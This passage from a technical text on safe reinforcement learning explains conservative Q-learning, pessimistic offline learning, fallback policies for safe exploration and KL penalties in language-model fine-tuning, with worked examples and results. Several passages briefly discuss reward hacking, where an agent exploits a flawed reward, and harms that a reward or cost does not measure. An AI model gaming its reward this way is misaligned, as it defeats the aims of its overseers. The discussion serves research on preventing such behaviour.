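The other family leaves the policy free and changes the value estimates. Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, add two terms to the usual training objective:

$$\min_Q \; \alpha\Big(\mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \mu}[Q(s,a)] - \mathbb{E}_{s \sim D,\, a \sim \hat\pi_\beta}[Q(s,a)]\Big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{(s,a,s') \sim D}\Big[\big(Q(s,a) - y\big)^2\Big].$$

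Here $D$ is the dataset, $\hat\pi_\beta$ gives the frequency of each recorded action, and $\mu$ is a distribution over actions the new policy might take.

- The first term lowers the values of the actions that $\mu$ favors.
- The second term raises the values of recorded actions, which roughly cancels the first where $\mu$ and the data agree.
- The last term is ordinary value learning, where $y$ is the recorded reward plus the discounted value of the next state.
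- The weight $\alpha$ sets the amount of pessimism.

If the values fit in a table, setting the derivative to zero gives

$$Q(s,a) = y - \alpha\left(\frac{\mu(a \mid s)}{\hat\pi_\beta(a \mid s)} - 1\right).$$

Suppose people took action A 90% of the time and action B 10% of the time, the new policy would take each half the time, and $\alpha = 0.1$. The estimated value of A rises by 0.04 and the estimated value of B falls by 0.40. The policy's average estimated value falls by 0.18, even though the estimate for A is now slightly too high.

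The guarantee therefore concerns the average. Kumar and colleagues prove that, if $\mu$ is the policy itself and $\alpha$ is large enough to outweigh the sampling error, then with high probability the policy's estimated value in each recorded state is no higher than its true value. With more data, a smaller $\alpha$ is enough. For simplicity, the proof assumes that every action appears at least occasionally in every recorded state. If an action never appears, the table has no squared error for it to counteract the first term, which can then lower the action's value without limit.

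Kumar and colleagues choose $\mu$ to give more weight to the actions with the highest current value estimates, so the penalty is largest for overestimated actions that the maximum would otherwise select. Adding this penalty to a standard algorithm takes fewer than 20 lines of code, and the resulting policies often earned two to five times the return of earlier offline methods. However, a lower bound on reward doesn't limit harm that the reward doesn't measure.

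### Subtracting an uncertainty penalty

A more direct form of pessimism subtracts a penalty that depends on how much data the agent has. In the two-action example, Chen and colleagues score each action by its lower confidence bound:

$$L(a) = \bar r(a) - b(a), \qquad b(a) = \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln(4A/\delta)}{N(a)}},$$

where $\bar r(a)$ is the average recorded reward, $N(a)$ is the number of times the action appears, $A$ is the number of actions and $\delta$ is the accepted chance that the bounds fail. With two actions and $\delta = 0.05$, the penalty is 0.10 for an action with 1,000 records and 3.19 for an action with one. To win, the worse action would now need a single lucky reward of about 4.1, and its chance of being chosen falls from 16% to about one in 45,000.

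The penalty shrinks with more data in the same way as the novelty bonus $1/\sqrt{n(s)}$. Jin and colleagues point out that pessimism reverses the sign of the bonus, because an offline agent can't learn any more about unfamiliar options.

For tasks with several steps, the algorithm subtracts the penalty at each one:

$$\hat Q(s,a) = \max\Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V(s') - b(s,a),\; 0 \Big\}.$$

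Here $\hat P$ gives the recorded frequencies of the next states, and $\hat V$ is the highest estimated value in each of them. Rewards are never negative in this setting, so zero is the worst possible return, and the algorithm assigns it to actions that never appear in the data. With enough demonstrations, the ten-step robot would then stay on the expert's path. These penalties also lower the estimated values of earlier actions, so the agent avoids a familiar action if it leads to states the data don't cover.

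When the agent can't count visits, researchers often base the penalty on how much several networks disagree. Li, Tang and colleagues warn in *Dealing with the Unknown* (2021) that such methods depend heavily on the quality of the uncertainty estimate and how much weight it gets. They instead extend the conservative objective from unfamiliar actions to unfamiliar states, so that an agent that reaches an unfamiliar state tends to return to familiar ones.

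### Why covering one good policy is enough

A pessimistic agent's guarantee need not be weak when most of the possible actions are missing from the data, because its loss depends only on how well the data cover the policy we compare it with. To see why for a single decision, let $a^*$ be the action we compare with and $\hat a$ the one with the highest lower bound, and suppose that each action's recorded average is within $b(a)$ of its true value $r(a)$.

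1. A lower bound never exceeds the true value, so $r(\hat a) \ge L(\hat a)$.
2. The agent chose $\hat a$ because its lower bound was the highest, so $L(\hat a) \ge L(a^*)$.
3. The lower bound of $a^*$ is at most two penalties below its true value, so $L(a^*) \ge r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$.

Together these give $r(\hat a) \ge r(a^*) - 2b(a^*)$, a bound that does not depend on the uncertainty about $\hat a$. An agent that maximizes the plain average can lose up to $b(a^*) + b(\hat a)$, and $b(\hat a)$ is very large if the agent picks an action with almost no data.

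The number of records of $a^*$ is roughly the size of the dataset $N$ times that action's share of the data. Chen and colleagues write the share as $1/C^*$ and obtain

$$r(a^*) - r(\hat a) \le 4\sqrt{\frac{C^* \ln(4A/\delta)}{N}}$$

with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the dataset is large enough. They credit this theorem to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021). With four actions, 10,000 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the loss is at most 0.10 if 95% of the records show the best action. If only 1% do, the bound is 0.96, which is nearly useless when rewards range from 0 to 1. Expert data is favorable because most of it concerns actions worth taking, and the data it lacks mostly concern actions that a good policy would avoid anyway.

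Over many steps, $C^*$ becomes the largest ratio, across all state-action pairs, of how often the best policy visits a pair to how often that pair occurs in the data. The guarantee for guided learning had a similar constant but only required the guide to reach the right states, because the learner could then experiment with actions. An offline learner can't experiment, so its data must also contain the right actions. Yin, Wang and Wang (2025), in *On the Statistical Complexity for Offline and Low-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning with Structures*, describe covering one optimal policy as arguably the weakest assumption under which an algorithm can accurately learn the optimal value. Older analyses required data on everything any policy might do, which no careful expert would supply.

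If the data never show the shortcut in the ten-step task, $C^*$ is infinite when the comparison policy takes the shortcut. Steier (2025) notes in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* that reliable improvement is then impossible without further assumptions. The agent can still match the expert on the long route, because the guarantee also holds when the expert is the comparison policy.

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (2026) gives a related bound for tasks with a single decision per situation and a learned reward. Its coverage measure is the average of 1/*p*, where *p* is the probability that a reference policy gives to the best answer. A model that finds the best answer one time in a million has a coverage measure of a million, and the bound on its loss is about 1,000 times as large as for a model that finds it half the time. The paper notes that the pessimistic policy is hard to compute,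 because the algorithm requires the size of the estimation error and the coverage of every candidate policy.

### Good behavior from wrong rewards

If pessimism keeps an agent close enough to its data, the agent might behave well even when its reward is wrong. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* by training about 16,000 agents. They took standard datasets of simulated robots and replaced the true rewards with zeros, random numbers between 0 and 1, or the negative of the true reward. An agent that maximizes the negated reward by trial and error would learn to do the task as badly as possible.

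The table shows how ATAC, a strongly pessimistic algorithm, scores under the true reward. A random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward without falling, the walker has two legs, and the half-cheetah is a running robot whose episodes never end early. "Medium" data come from a mediocre policy, "replay" data come from a learner's successive policies, and "medium-expert" data mix mediocre and expert behavior.

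| Dataset | Recorded behavior | Clone | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Negated reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, medium | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, medium replay | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Walker, expert | 107 | 108 | 110 | 108 | 107 | 108 |
| Half-cheetah, medium-expert | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

On the medium hopper data, all three wrong rewards produced better policies than the true one, and those agents fell less. The recorded hopper stayed up for an average of 457 steps out of a possible 1,000, the clone for 541, the agent with the true reward for 808, and the agent with the negated reward for 998.

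Li and colleagues attribute this to the recordings, which stop when the hopper falls and so contain no data on what follows. A pessimistic agent gives a very low value to anything the data does not cover, so it rates falling as very bad under every reward, even one that punishes hopping. The agent can stay within the data for long only by staying upright, and in this dataset the hoppers that stay up longest also move forward. A clone does not account for later consequences because it copies each step separately, including the steps that lead to a fall.

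"Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning" proves that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately maximizes whatever reward it gets, subject to the constraint that the agent stays within the data's support over the long run. The paper calls this tendency to stay within the data a survival instinct. If every policy that satisfies the constraint is good, the reward hardly matters. If the data contain only safe states, and some policy can remain among them, the learned policy will, with high probability, visit only safe states.

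In the half-cheetah experiments, the constraint left the agent too much freedom. All the recordings have the same length, and the agent could stay within the mixed dataset whether it ran well or badly. With the negated reward, it ran worse than the clone. The hopper's replay data also contain many ways to stay up, and there the true reward made a large difference. More diverse data therefore let an agent gain more from a correct reward but protect it less from a wrong one.

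To test safety directly, Li and colleagues deleted every step with a safety cost from 16 datasets and trained ordinary offline agents on the rest, with the usual rewards. One of these agents, ATAC, stayed within the cost limit on 9 datasets, compared with 7 for the best specialized safe-learning algorithm on each dataset. But removing unsafe examples from the data does not reliably remove unsafe behavior from the policy. On the four tasks that involve moving in a circle, ATAC's costs were about three to six times the limit.

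The experiments also helped the agents in two ways. Li and colleagues chose the amount of pessimism separately for each dataset and each wrong reward, from up to four settings, and picked the setting with the best true score. Engineers who had only the wrong reward couldn't do this. For the hopper and walker, the researchers also removed the recorded moments of falling from the wrong-reward datasets, since otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling over. Not every offline algorithm was robust. On the medium walker data, conservative Q-learning scored 81 with the true reward but only 2 with zero reward.

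Still, this is direct evidence that data can restrict behavior regardless of the reward, which should also make reward hacking harder if the data contain no hacks. The same effect makes bad data hard to fix. Li and colleagues warn that offline learning can reproduce social biases in a dataset, and that new reward labels can't easily correct them.

### What pessimism rules out

An uncertainty penalty lowers the score of a rarely recorded action whether the action is disastrous or an improvement. Suppose a familiar action has an average reward of 0.5 over 1,000 records, and a new one has an average of 0.9 over ten. With the penalty above, the familiar action scores 0.40 and the new one −0.11. If its average held, the new action would need 41 records to score higher than the familiar one. An agent that explores could collect the other 31 in an afternoon, but an offline agent can't collect new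 records.

In *Bellman-Consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021) argue that too much pessimism can be as damaging as too little because it prevents the discovery of good policies. They object to subtracting a penalty at every state and action, because the penalties add up over successive steps. Their method instead applies pessimism once to the policy as a whole, by considering all the value functions consistent with the data and judging the policy by the lowest value that any of them gives it at the start of the task.

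Making the penalties more precise also helps. The simplest penalty for tasks with many steps is set as if an action's outcome could vary as much as the total return can. Chen and colleagues instead base it on how much the estimated value of the next state varies in the data. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 10,000 records of an action that always leads to the same next state, this reduces the penalty from about 1 to about 0.01, ignoring constants and logarithms. They prove that no algorithm could manage with much less data in the worst case.

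The same problem appears in experiments. *Reducing Conservativeness Oriented Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021) mixed expert and random recordings of the walker and the half-cheetah, and conservative Q-learning did worse as the random share grew. That method treats common actions as trustworthy, but many common actions in such a mixture are bad. Steier recommends estimating the data's coverage before using a policy, and collecting more data where coverage is poor instead of relying on the algorithm.

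### When offline learning beats cloning

When demonstrations are flawless and plentiful, cloning is simpler than offline learning and often just as good. Offline learning is more useful when their quality is mixed. Suppose that at each step of the ten-step task, demonstrators advance only half the time and otherwise end the attempt harmlessly. A perfect clone completes the task with probability $0.5^{10}$, about 0.1%. With enough recordings, offline learning can use the rewards to learn which action leads to success at each step and complete the task every time. Cloning only the successful recordings would also work here, but it fails when no recording is good from start to finish. Offline learning can join the good first half of one recording to the good second half of another if they pass through the same state.

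Kumar, Hong and colleagues (2022), in *Should I Run Offline Reinforcement Learning or Behavioral Cloning?*, show that offline reinforcement learning can outperform behavioral cloning even on expert data. This can happen when only a few states are critical, meaning that few of the available actions there are good. In the other states, many actions work, so there is no need to match the expert's exact choice. They also find that offline reinforcement learning on sufficiently noisy, suboptimal data can outperform behavioral cloning on expert data, especially on long tasks. Such data show what happens after a mistake and how to recover from it.

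The advantage isn't dependable, though. Li and colleagues also compared the two approaches on 15 simulated robot-arm tasks, using 10 clean recordings and 100 noisy ones for each task. With the true reward, ATAC beat the clone on nine tasks and lost on six. ATAC succeeded 48% of the time at pushing an object, compared with 19% for the clone, but only 41% of the time at picking an object from a bin, compared with 72% for the clone. Li and colleagues suspect overfitting or the difficulty of estimating values over long tasks.

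## Exploring online with a safe policy to fall back on

An agent that acts while it learns can collect data that an offline agent lacks, but its mistakes have real consequences. Several methods reduce the danger by keeping a trusted policy ready to take over. The agent tries unfamiliar actions while that looks safe enough, so it moves away from its prior policy gradually. The main difficulty is deciding when to return control to the trusted policy.

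### Adding noise to a baseline

García and Fernández (2014), in *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning*, begin with a baseline controller that does a task safely but not very well. Their agent first clones it by storing pairs of states and actions. In a new state, the agent finds the nearest stored state and takes the action that goes with it. A risk function decides whether the nearest one is near enough:

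$$\varrho(s) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \min_j d(s, s_j) < \theta \\ 1 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $d$ is the distance between two states, and $\theta$ is the average distance that the baseline moves in one step. A state therefore counts as risky if it is farther from every state in memory than the baseline moves in an average step.

To explore, the agent adds random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to the stored action. If it reaches an unknown state, the baseline takes over until the agent returns to a known one. The agent learns only from attempts whose total reward is within 5% of the best so far. From these attempts, it keeps the noisy actions that did better than expected and adds the new states to its memory.

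In a simulated parking task, the results depended heavily on the noise level $\sigma$. With $\sigma = 0.0009$, the car hit nothing in 500 attempts but parked only slightly better than the baseline. With $\sigma = 0.09$, the average reward per attempt rose from the baseline's 4.75 to about 6.1, but the car had 79 collisions. Ten times more noise than that caused far more collisions and earned less reward. In one run at $\sigma = 0.09$, the agent first shortened the baseline's route around the top of an obstacle, then found a shorter one around the bottom and eventually dropped the old route from memory. The agent could therefore discover a route the baseline never took, but in this task the settings that avoided every collision also kept performance close to the baseline's.

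The method also depends on the quality of the starting policy. In a helicopter simulation, García and Fernández tried a starting policy that crashed occasionally. The agent still learned to hover almost optimally, but it crashed more often while learning than an agent with a crash-free starting policy. When the starting policy crashed in nearly every episode, the agent's performance stalled at a mediocre level. Familiar states are also not always safe. When the researchers tripled the random disturbance in the car's steering after the cloning stage, the car kept hitting the wall even with $\sigma = 0$.

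Ainsworth, Barnes and Srinivasa, in *Mo' States Mo' Problems*, use a simpler response to unfamiliar states, which is to end the attempt with no further reward. They wanted faster learning more than safety, since an agent that never leaves the expert's territory has less to explore. If an attempt lasts $H$ steps, each worth between 0 and 1, the best policy under this rule satisfies

$$J(\pi_E) - J(\hat\pi) \le H \sum_{s \notin \hat S} h(s),$$

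where $\hat S$ is the set of permitted states and $h(s)$ is the probability that the expert $\pi_E$ visits state $s$ during an attempt. If the forbidden states have a combined probability of 0.02, the agent gives up at most 2 points out of a possible 100 on a 100-step task. The bound compares the agent only with the expert, so it ignores any better route through forbidden states. An emergency stop also has to be safe in itself. A wheeled robot can usually stop where it is, but a helicopter in mid-air needs a policy that flies it back.

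### Switching policies on a cost budget

Wendl and colleagues base the switch on expected harm instead of distance. Their algorithm, SOOPER, has a prior policy $\hat\pi$ from a simulator or offline data, and a budget $d$ for the total cost of an attempt. It keeps a running total of the cost so far:

$$c_{<t} = \sum_{\tau=0}^{t-1} \gamma^\tau c(s_\tau, a_\tau).$$

It also learns a model that predicts the next state from the current state and action. In practice this is a group of neural networks, and the amount by which they disagree, $\sigma_n$, measures how uncertain the prediction is after $n$ episodes. When the learned policy proposes an action, the algorithm estimates what would happen if the agent took that action once and then followed the prior policy:

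$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{\hat\pi}\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda \|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\big) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

The ideal estimate would be the highest expected cost under any model that fits the data, but finding that model is intractable. The penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ makes $Q$ an upper bound on it. The agent takes the proposed action only if

$$c_{<t} + \gamma^t Q(s_t, a_t) < d,$$

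and otherwise the prior policy acts. The table shows some invented cases with a budget of 10 and no discounting.

| Proposed action | Cost so far | Predicted cost to come | Uncertainty penalty | Total | Policy in control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 3 | 4 | 1 | 8 | Learned |
| Unfamiliar | 3 | 4 | 4 | 11 | Prior |
| The same action after more data | 3 | 4 | 2 | 9 | Learned |
| The same action in an unlucky attempt | 5 | 4 | 2 | 11 | Prior |

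Every action that passes the test leaves enough of the budget for the prior policy to finish the attempt. When an attempt has gone well so far, more of the budget remains, so the agent can enter states that the prior policy would avoid.

### Planning in a learned model

The learned policy trains on imagined attempts inside the model, where accidents do no damage. Two changes to the reward determine what it learns there.

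A bonus proportional to the uncertainty $\|\sigma_n\|$ rewards the agent for exploring uncertain situations, while the safety test penalizes the same quantity. The agent therefore seeks out whatever it can learn the most from, as long as the worst-case cost stays within the budget. The data it collects reduces the uncertainty, so more actions pass the test in the next episode.

The second is a termination signal. When an imagined action would fail the safety test, the imagined attempt ends, and the agent receives a low estimate of the reward the prior policy would have collected from there. If that estimate is 6, a plan that stays within the budget and earns 8 from that point is better than handing over. If no such plan exists, the agent loses nothing by letting the prior policy take over.

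When Wendl and colleagues removed the termination signal in two tasks, costs remained high because the agent received no feedback during training that its actions were triggering the prior policy. With the signal, the prior policy took over less often as training went on.

### The guarantees and their assumptions

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, SOOPER keeps the expected cost within the budget in every episode, including the first. They also bound the regret, which is the total reward lost during training compared with the best policy that respects the budget:

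$$R(N) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \big(J_r(\pi^*) - J_r(\pi_n)\big) \le O\big(\Gamma^{7/2} \sqrt{N}\big).$$

$\Gamma$ measures how much there is to learn about the environment. If it stayed constant, four times as many episodes would double the bound on total loss and halve the bound on average loss per episode. $\Gamma$ actually grows with $N$, but if it grows slowly enough, the average still shrinks toward zero. Some earlier methods guaranteed only that the final policy would be good, and allowed arbitrarily poor performance until then.

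Both results depend on several assumptions:

- The prior policy keeps its expected cost within the budget under every model that fits what the engineers know at the start.
- The true environment lies within the model's stated uncertainty.
- The next state, the reward and the cost change smoothly with the state and action, and the engineers know how fast they can change.
- Random disturbances are independent and normally distributed.

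The assumption about the prior policy matters most, because if that policy would exceed the budget, the algorithm has nothing safer to switch to. The assumption about uncertainty is hard to verify for neural networks, although Wendl and colleagues found their networks' estimates reliable in practice.

The safety guarantee also applies to an average, so it doesn't rule out accidents. In one of the simulated tasks, the agent incurs a cost of 1 whenever it bumps into a vase, and an agent that stays within its cost budget may still bump into some. To prevent harm that must never happen, engineers would need a constraint on particular states, which the researchers leave to future work. They note that a separate cost prevents the agent from gaining reward through harmful behavior, but this only works for harm that the cost function measures.

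### Results in simulation and on a race car

For five simulated tasks, including walking robots and a race car, the researchers trained prior policies with the wrong physics (different pole lengths, motor strengths or friction, for example) and then continued training with the right physics. SOOPER's measured cost, averaged over 128 attempts at a time, stayed within the limit throughout training on all five tasks. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every competing algorithm that also stayed within the limit. SOOPER stayed safe even when the researchers added uniform noise of up to 0.25 to actions that range from −1 to 1, which violates the assumption that disturbances are normally distributed.

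In another experiment, the researchers collected 2 million transitions (single steps) from a task in which a robot steers past hazards toward a goal. They used pessimistic offline learning to obtain a prior policy that met the cost limit, then used SOOPER to improve it online. SOOPER outperformed the other algorithms and stayed within the limit.

The most realistic test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tires, with 60 control decisions per second and delays in steering and position measurements. In five repetitions, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of a prior policy from a simulator and kept the measured cost within the limit throughout. It also improved on a prior policy trained on only 25,000 recorded steps of real driving, or roughly ten minutes.

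SOOPER uses a prior policy both as a fallback and as a starting point for learning. Another experiment tested these uses separately, on a version of the steering task with the goal's radius halved to make it harder to find. An agent that used the prior policy only as a fallback, and otherwise learned from scratch, failed to master the task in 200 episodes. An agent that started from the prior policy and braked whenever it faced danger, instead of falling back on that policy, stayed safe but learned more slowly than SOOPER.

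However, a fallback policy doesn't have to know the task. In *Reinforcement Learning by Guided Safe Exploration* (Yang, Simão and colleagues, 2023), a "guide" first learns in a simulator or laboratory, where accidents are acceptable. It receives costs for unsafe behavior and a bonus for exploring, but no reward for any particular task. A "student" then learns the real task. Training initially pushes the student to act like the guide, and this pressure weakens as the student becomes safer. The same guide can help with many tasks, provided that the dangers in the real world work as they did in the simulator or laboratory.

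### When there are too few demonstrations

This caution can stop learning altogether. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Minimal Supervision*, Quessy, Richardson and East (2025) studied agents that use demonstrations to learn a safe set, which contains the states from which the agent expects to be able to finish the task. The agent plans with a learned model and avoids leaving this set. Its training data contains successful attempts and deliberate violations, which show where the dangers begin.

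They varied the number of demonstrations in three simulated navigation tasks. The agent saw only images and earned nothing until it reached the goal.

| Task | Demonstrations needed, original method | With optimistic forgetting |
|---|---|---|
| Steer around a block by setting velocity | 125 | 25 |
| Pass through a narrow pipe between two chambers | 50 | not stated |
| Steer around a block by setting acceleration | never learned reliably | 125 |

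Below these thresholds the agent earned no reward at all. With too few demonstrations, its first policy often fails to reach the goal. Training on these failures lowers the estimated value of the states along the way and removes them from the safe set. The agent then doesn't go as far, fails again and removes more states. After 50 online updates in the first task, the agent predicted that every move would be unsafe and stayed where it started.

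Quessy and colleagues interrupt this cycle with a method they call optimistic forgetting. After every 25 episodes, the algorithm deletes those episodes from the training data if the agent's return, on a scale from 0 to 1, is below 0.5. The demonstrations then keep their influence, and the safe set still extends toward the goal. This works only if some demonstrations reach the goal. It also seems risky when failures are dangerous, because a deleted episode may contain the only record of a hazard. The table shows improvements in reaching the goal, but not whether forgetting leads to more collisions.

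### Learning to predict failures

Some methods learn to recognize danger from failures instead of relying on a policy already shown to be safe. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) train a "safety critic" that estimates the probability that an action will lead to catastrophic failure. They take the penalty from conservative Q-learning, which lowers the estimated rewards of unfamiliar actions, and reverse its sign so that the critic overestimates the danger of those actions. Before each step, the agent samples up to 100 actions from its policy, looking for one whose estimated danger is below a threshold. If none qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest estimated danger.

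In five simulated robot tasks, this reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods, with similar or better task performance. But many failures remained even when the researchers set the permitted failure probability to zero. The critic learns to recognize failure only from examples, so an agent without earlier data has to fail a few times first. Once the critic had some experience, failures became rare, and the average fell below the specified limit after about 500 episodes.

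Demonstrations can supply those examples in advance. Li, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Failure-Aware RL*, collect three kinds for each task:

- Task demonstrations show how to succeed, and train the policy that will later explore.
- Recovery demonstrations show how to get out of situations that are about to go wrong, and train a separate recovery policy.
- Failure demonstrations show how things go wrong, and help train a model that predicts failures a few steps ahead.

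During online learning, the recovery policy replaces any action that the model classifies as too dangerous. For a real robot arm, a person needed 30 to 60 minutes per task to record all three kinds of data by remote control, which included deliberately steering the arm into failures.

The arm had to push a fragile object past a wall, push an object around a moving obstacle, and kick a ball toward a target without sending it off the field. Over 50 training episodes per task, the method reduced failures that needed human intervention by an average of 73.1% compared with the same learning algorithm without protection. Online training with this protection also raised task performance by an average of 11.3% over its starting level, although the unprotected algorithm ended slightly ahead on the fragile-object task. Li and colleagues explain both benefits with a theorem that assumes safe actions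 earn more reward on average. This assumption is plausible when a failure spoils the attempt, but it would not hold where a dangerous shortcut earns a high reward.

In simulation, with a million steps of training per task, the average reduction was smaller, at 43.6%. The protected agents still failed in about 880 to 3,400 episodes, depending on the task, far too many for expensive equipment. The results depended heavily on the quality of the failure predictor. When the researchers replaced it with a simpler safety critic, failures in the simulated ball task rose from 879 to 1,687.

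### Why offline-trained agents often get worse at first

An agent that performed well after offline training often gets worse when it starts learning online, which is when mistakes begin to matter. One cause is pessimism, which can leave the estimated value of even a good action far below its true value.

Suppose a familiar action earns 0.8 on average but has an estimated value of 0.2, and a mediocre action earns 0.4 but has an estimated value of 0.1. After offline training, the agent correctly prefers the familiar action. It then explores online, tries the mediocre action, receives 0.4 and corrects that estimate. The mediocre action now looks twice as good as the familiar one, so the agent switches to it and loses half its reward. It recovers only after it tries the familiar action again and corrects that estimate too.

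Nakamoto and colleagues (2023) address this in *Cal-QL*, a modification of conservative Q-learning. The algorithm stops lowering an action's value once it reaches the average return that the recorded policy earned from the same state. In the objective, this means replacing $Q(s,a)$ in the term that lowers values with

$$\max\big(Q(s,a),\, V^{\mu}(s)\big),$$

where $V^{\mu}(s)$ is that average return. If the recorded policy earned 0.6, the pessimism no longer pushes the familiar action's value down to 0.2. A value near 0.6 is still cautious, but it is high enough that the discovery of an action worth 0.4 doesn't tempt the agent away.

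Safety constraints can also disrupt a pretrained policy. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the policies from their simulated tasks with three standard algorithms for learning under safety constraints. On the task of pushing a puck within a boundary, the resulting policies had average returns of 95 to 421, compared with 4,594 for Failure-Aware RL. The researchers suspect that the standard algorithms lead the policy into situations where its earlier training no longer helps.

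Their own method avoids pessimistic value estimates in the policy that explores. It first clones the demonstrations, then trains both offline and online with an objective that limits how much each update can change an action's probability. On the real arm, average returns rose on all three tasks after online training, with or without the recovery policy.

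## Penalties for moving away from a reference policy

During training, a KL penalty keeps an agent's policy close to a frozen reference policy, usually its own starting point, whereas a safe fallback policy restricts the agent later, while it acts. Developers have used KL penalties mostly on language models, where the reference is a model that already writes sensible text.

### The objective and its optimum

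For a prompt $x$ and an output $y$, training looks for the policy that maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The new policy is the first argument of the divergence, so making an output common when it is rare under the reference policy adds a large penalty. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the penalty per nat of divergence. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving one nat away from the reference policy improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than 0.1.

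The best policy has a simple formula:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_{y} \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

It multiplies the reference probability of each output by $e^{r/\beta}$, then divides by $Z$ so that the probabilities add up to 1. The proof takes three steps:

1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives $r = \beta \ln(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \ln Z$.
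2. Substituting this for the reward in the objective cancels the reference policy and leaves $\beta \ln Z - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$.
3. $Z$ doesn't depend on $\pi$, and a divergence is never negative. The objective is therefore highest when $D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) = 0$, which means $\pi = \pi^*$.

Suppose the reference policy gives an ordinary answer 90% of the time and a better one 10% of the time, with rewards of 0.5 and 0.7. With $\beta = 1$, the probability of the better answer rises only to 12%. With $\beta = 0.1$ it rises to 45%, and with $\beta = 0.05$ to 86%.

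An output with a reference probability of zero stays at zero, because zero times any number is zero. Lambert's *Lecture 10* calls the optimum a "reward-tilted reference" that stays inside the reference's support. A language model's support contains every text, so the penalty's effect depends on how much it lets the probability of a very unlikely text rise.

### From melodies to human feedback

The penalty comes from a branch of control theory called KL control. Jaques, Gu and colleagues (2016), in *Sequence Tutor*, applied it to a neural network that had learned to write melodies by predicting the next note. The network's melodies wandered, and the researchers wanted to improve their structure without losing variety or what the network had learned from data. They rewarded the network for following rules of music theory and penalized divergence from a frozen copy of the original. Listeners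 found the results significantly more pleasing. The same method helped a network that writes molecules as strings of characters produce more valid molecules. Jaques and colleagues also pointed out that hand-written rewards often can't be fully trusted.

Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, brought the penalty to training from human feedback. People chose the best of four texts, a reward model learned to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning then trained GPT-2, an early language model, on the modified reward

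$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) - \beta \ln \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Averaged over the policy's own outputs, the last term equals $\beta$ times the KL divergence. Ziegler and colleagues included it to keep outputs varied, to keep the policy in the range where the reward model is valid, and to keep text coherent and on topic. The second reason is close to a defense against reward hacking, but their main concern was the quality of the text. They expected that, without the penalty, a policy rewarded by a classifier of positive sentiment would write incoherent continuations.

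Runs with the same $\beta$ sometimes ended at quite different divergences, which made them hard to compare. In some experiments, Ziegler and colleagues therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted the coefficient during training:

$$e_t = \text{clip}\left(\frac{D_t - D_{\text{target}}}{D_{\text{target}}},\, -0.2,\, 0.2\right), \qquad \beta_{t+1} = \beta_t(1 + 0.1\, e_t).$$

If the target KL divergence from the reference policy is 10 nats and the policy is at 15, the relative error of 0.5 is clipped to 0.2 and the penalty coefficient $\beta$ rises by 2%. $\beta$ keeps rising until the divergence falls back to the target. "Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" used targets of 6 nats for descriptive writing and 10 for positive sentiment.

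The penalty then became standard in training from human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), which describes OpenAI's InstructGPT models, reports that people rated the outputs best when the penalty's coefficient was about 0.01 to 0.02, and that 0 and 2 both gave poor results. Lambert notes that developers later switched back from adaptive coefficients to small fixed ones, and that many recipes for training on verifiable rewards have no penalty.

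### Fine-tuning as a Bayesian update

The optimum above has the same form as a Bayesian update, which multiplies the prior probability of each possibility by how well that possibility explains the evidence, then rescales the results to add up to 1. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) treats the reference model as the prior and $e^{r/\beta}$ as the evidence.

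The correspondence is clearest when the reward is the logarithm of a probability, such as the probability that a text is inoffensive. With $\beta = 1$, the optimal policy is then the reference model's distribution conditioned on the text being inoffensive. Suppose the reference model writes text A 90% of the time and text B 10% of the time, and A has a 50% chance of being inoffensive while B has a 100% chance. The updated probability of A is $0.45/(0.45 + 0.10) = 82\%$. Lowering $\beta$ has the same effect as counting this evidence more than once. With $\beta = 0.1$, the evidence counts ten times, and the probability of A falls to 0.9%.

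Without a penalty, the best policy produces only the text with the highest reward, or divides its outputs among several texts that tie. Korbak and colleagues stress that this would happen even with a perfect reward and unlimited exploration, so it is separate from reward hacking. In their view, the penalty explains why fine-tuned models stay fluent and varied.

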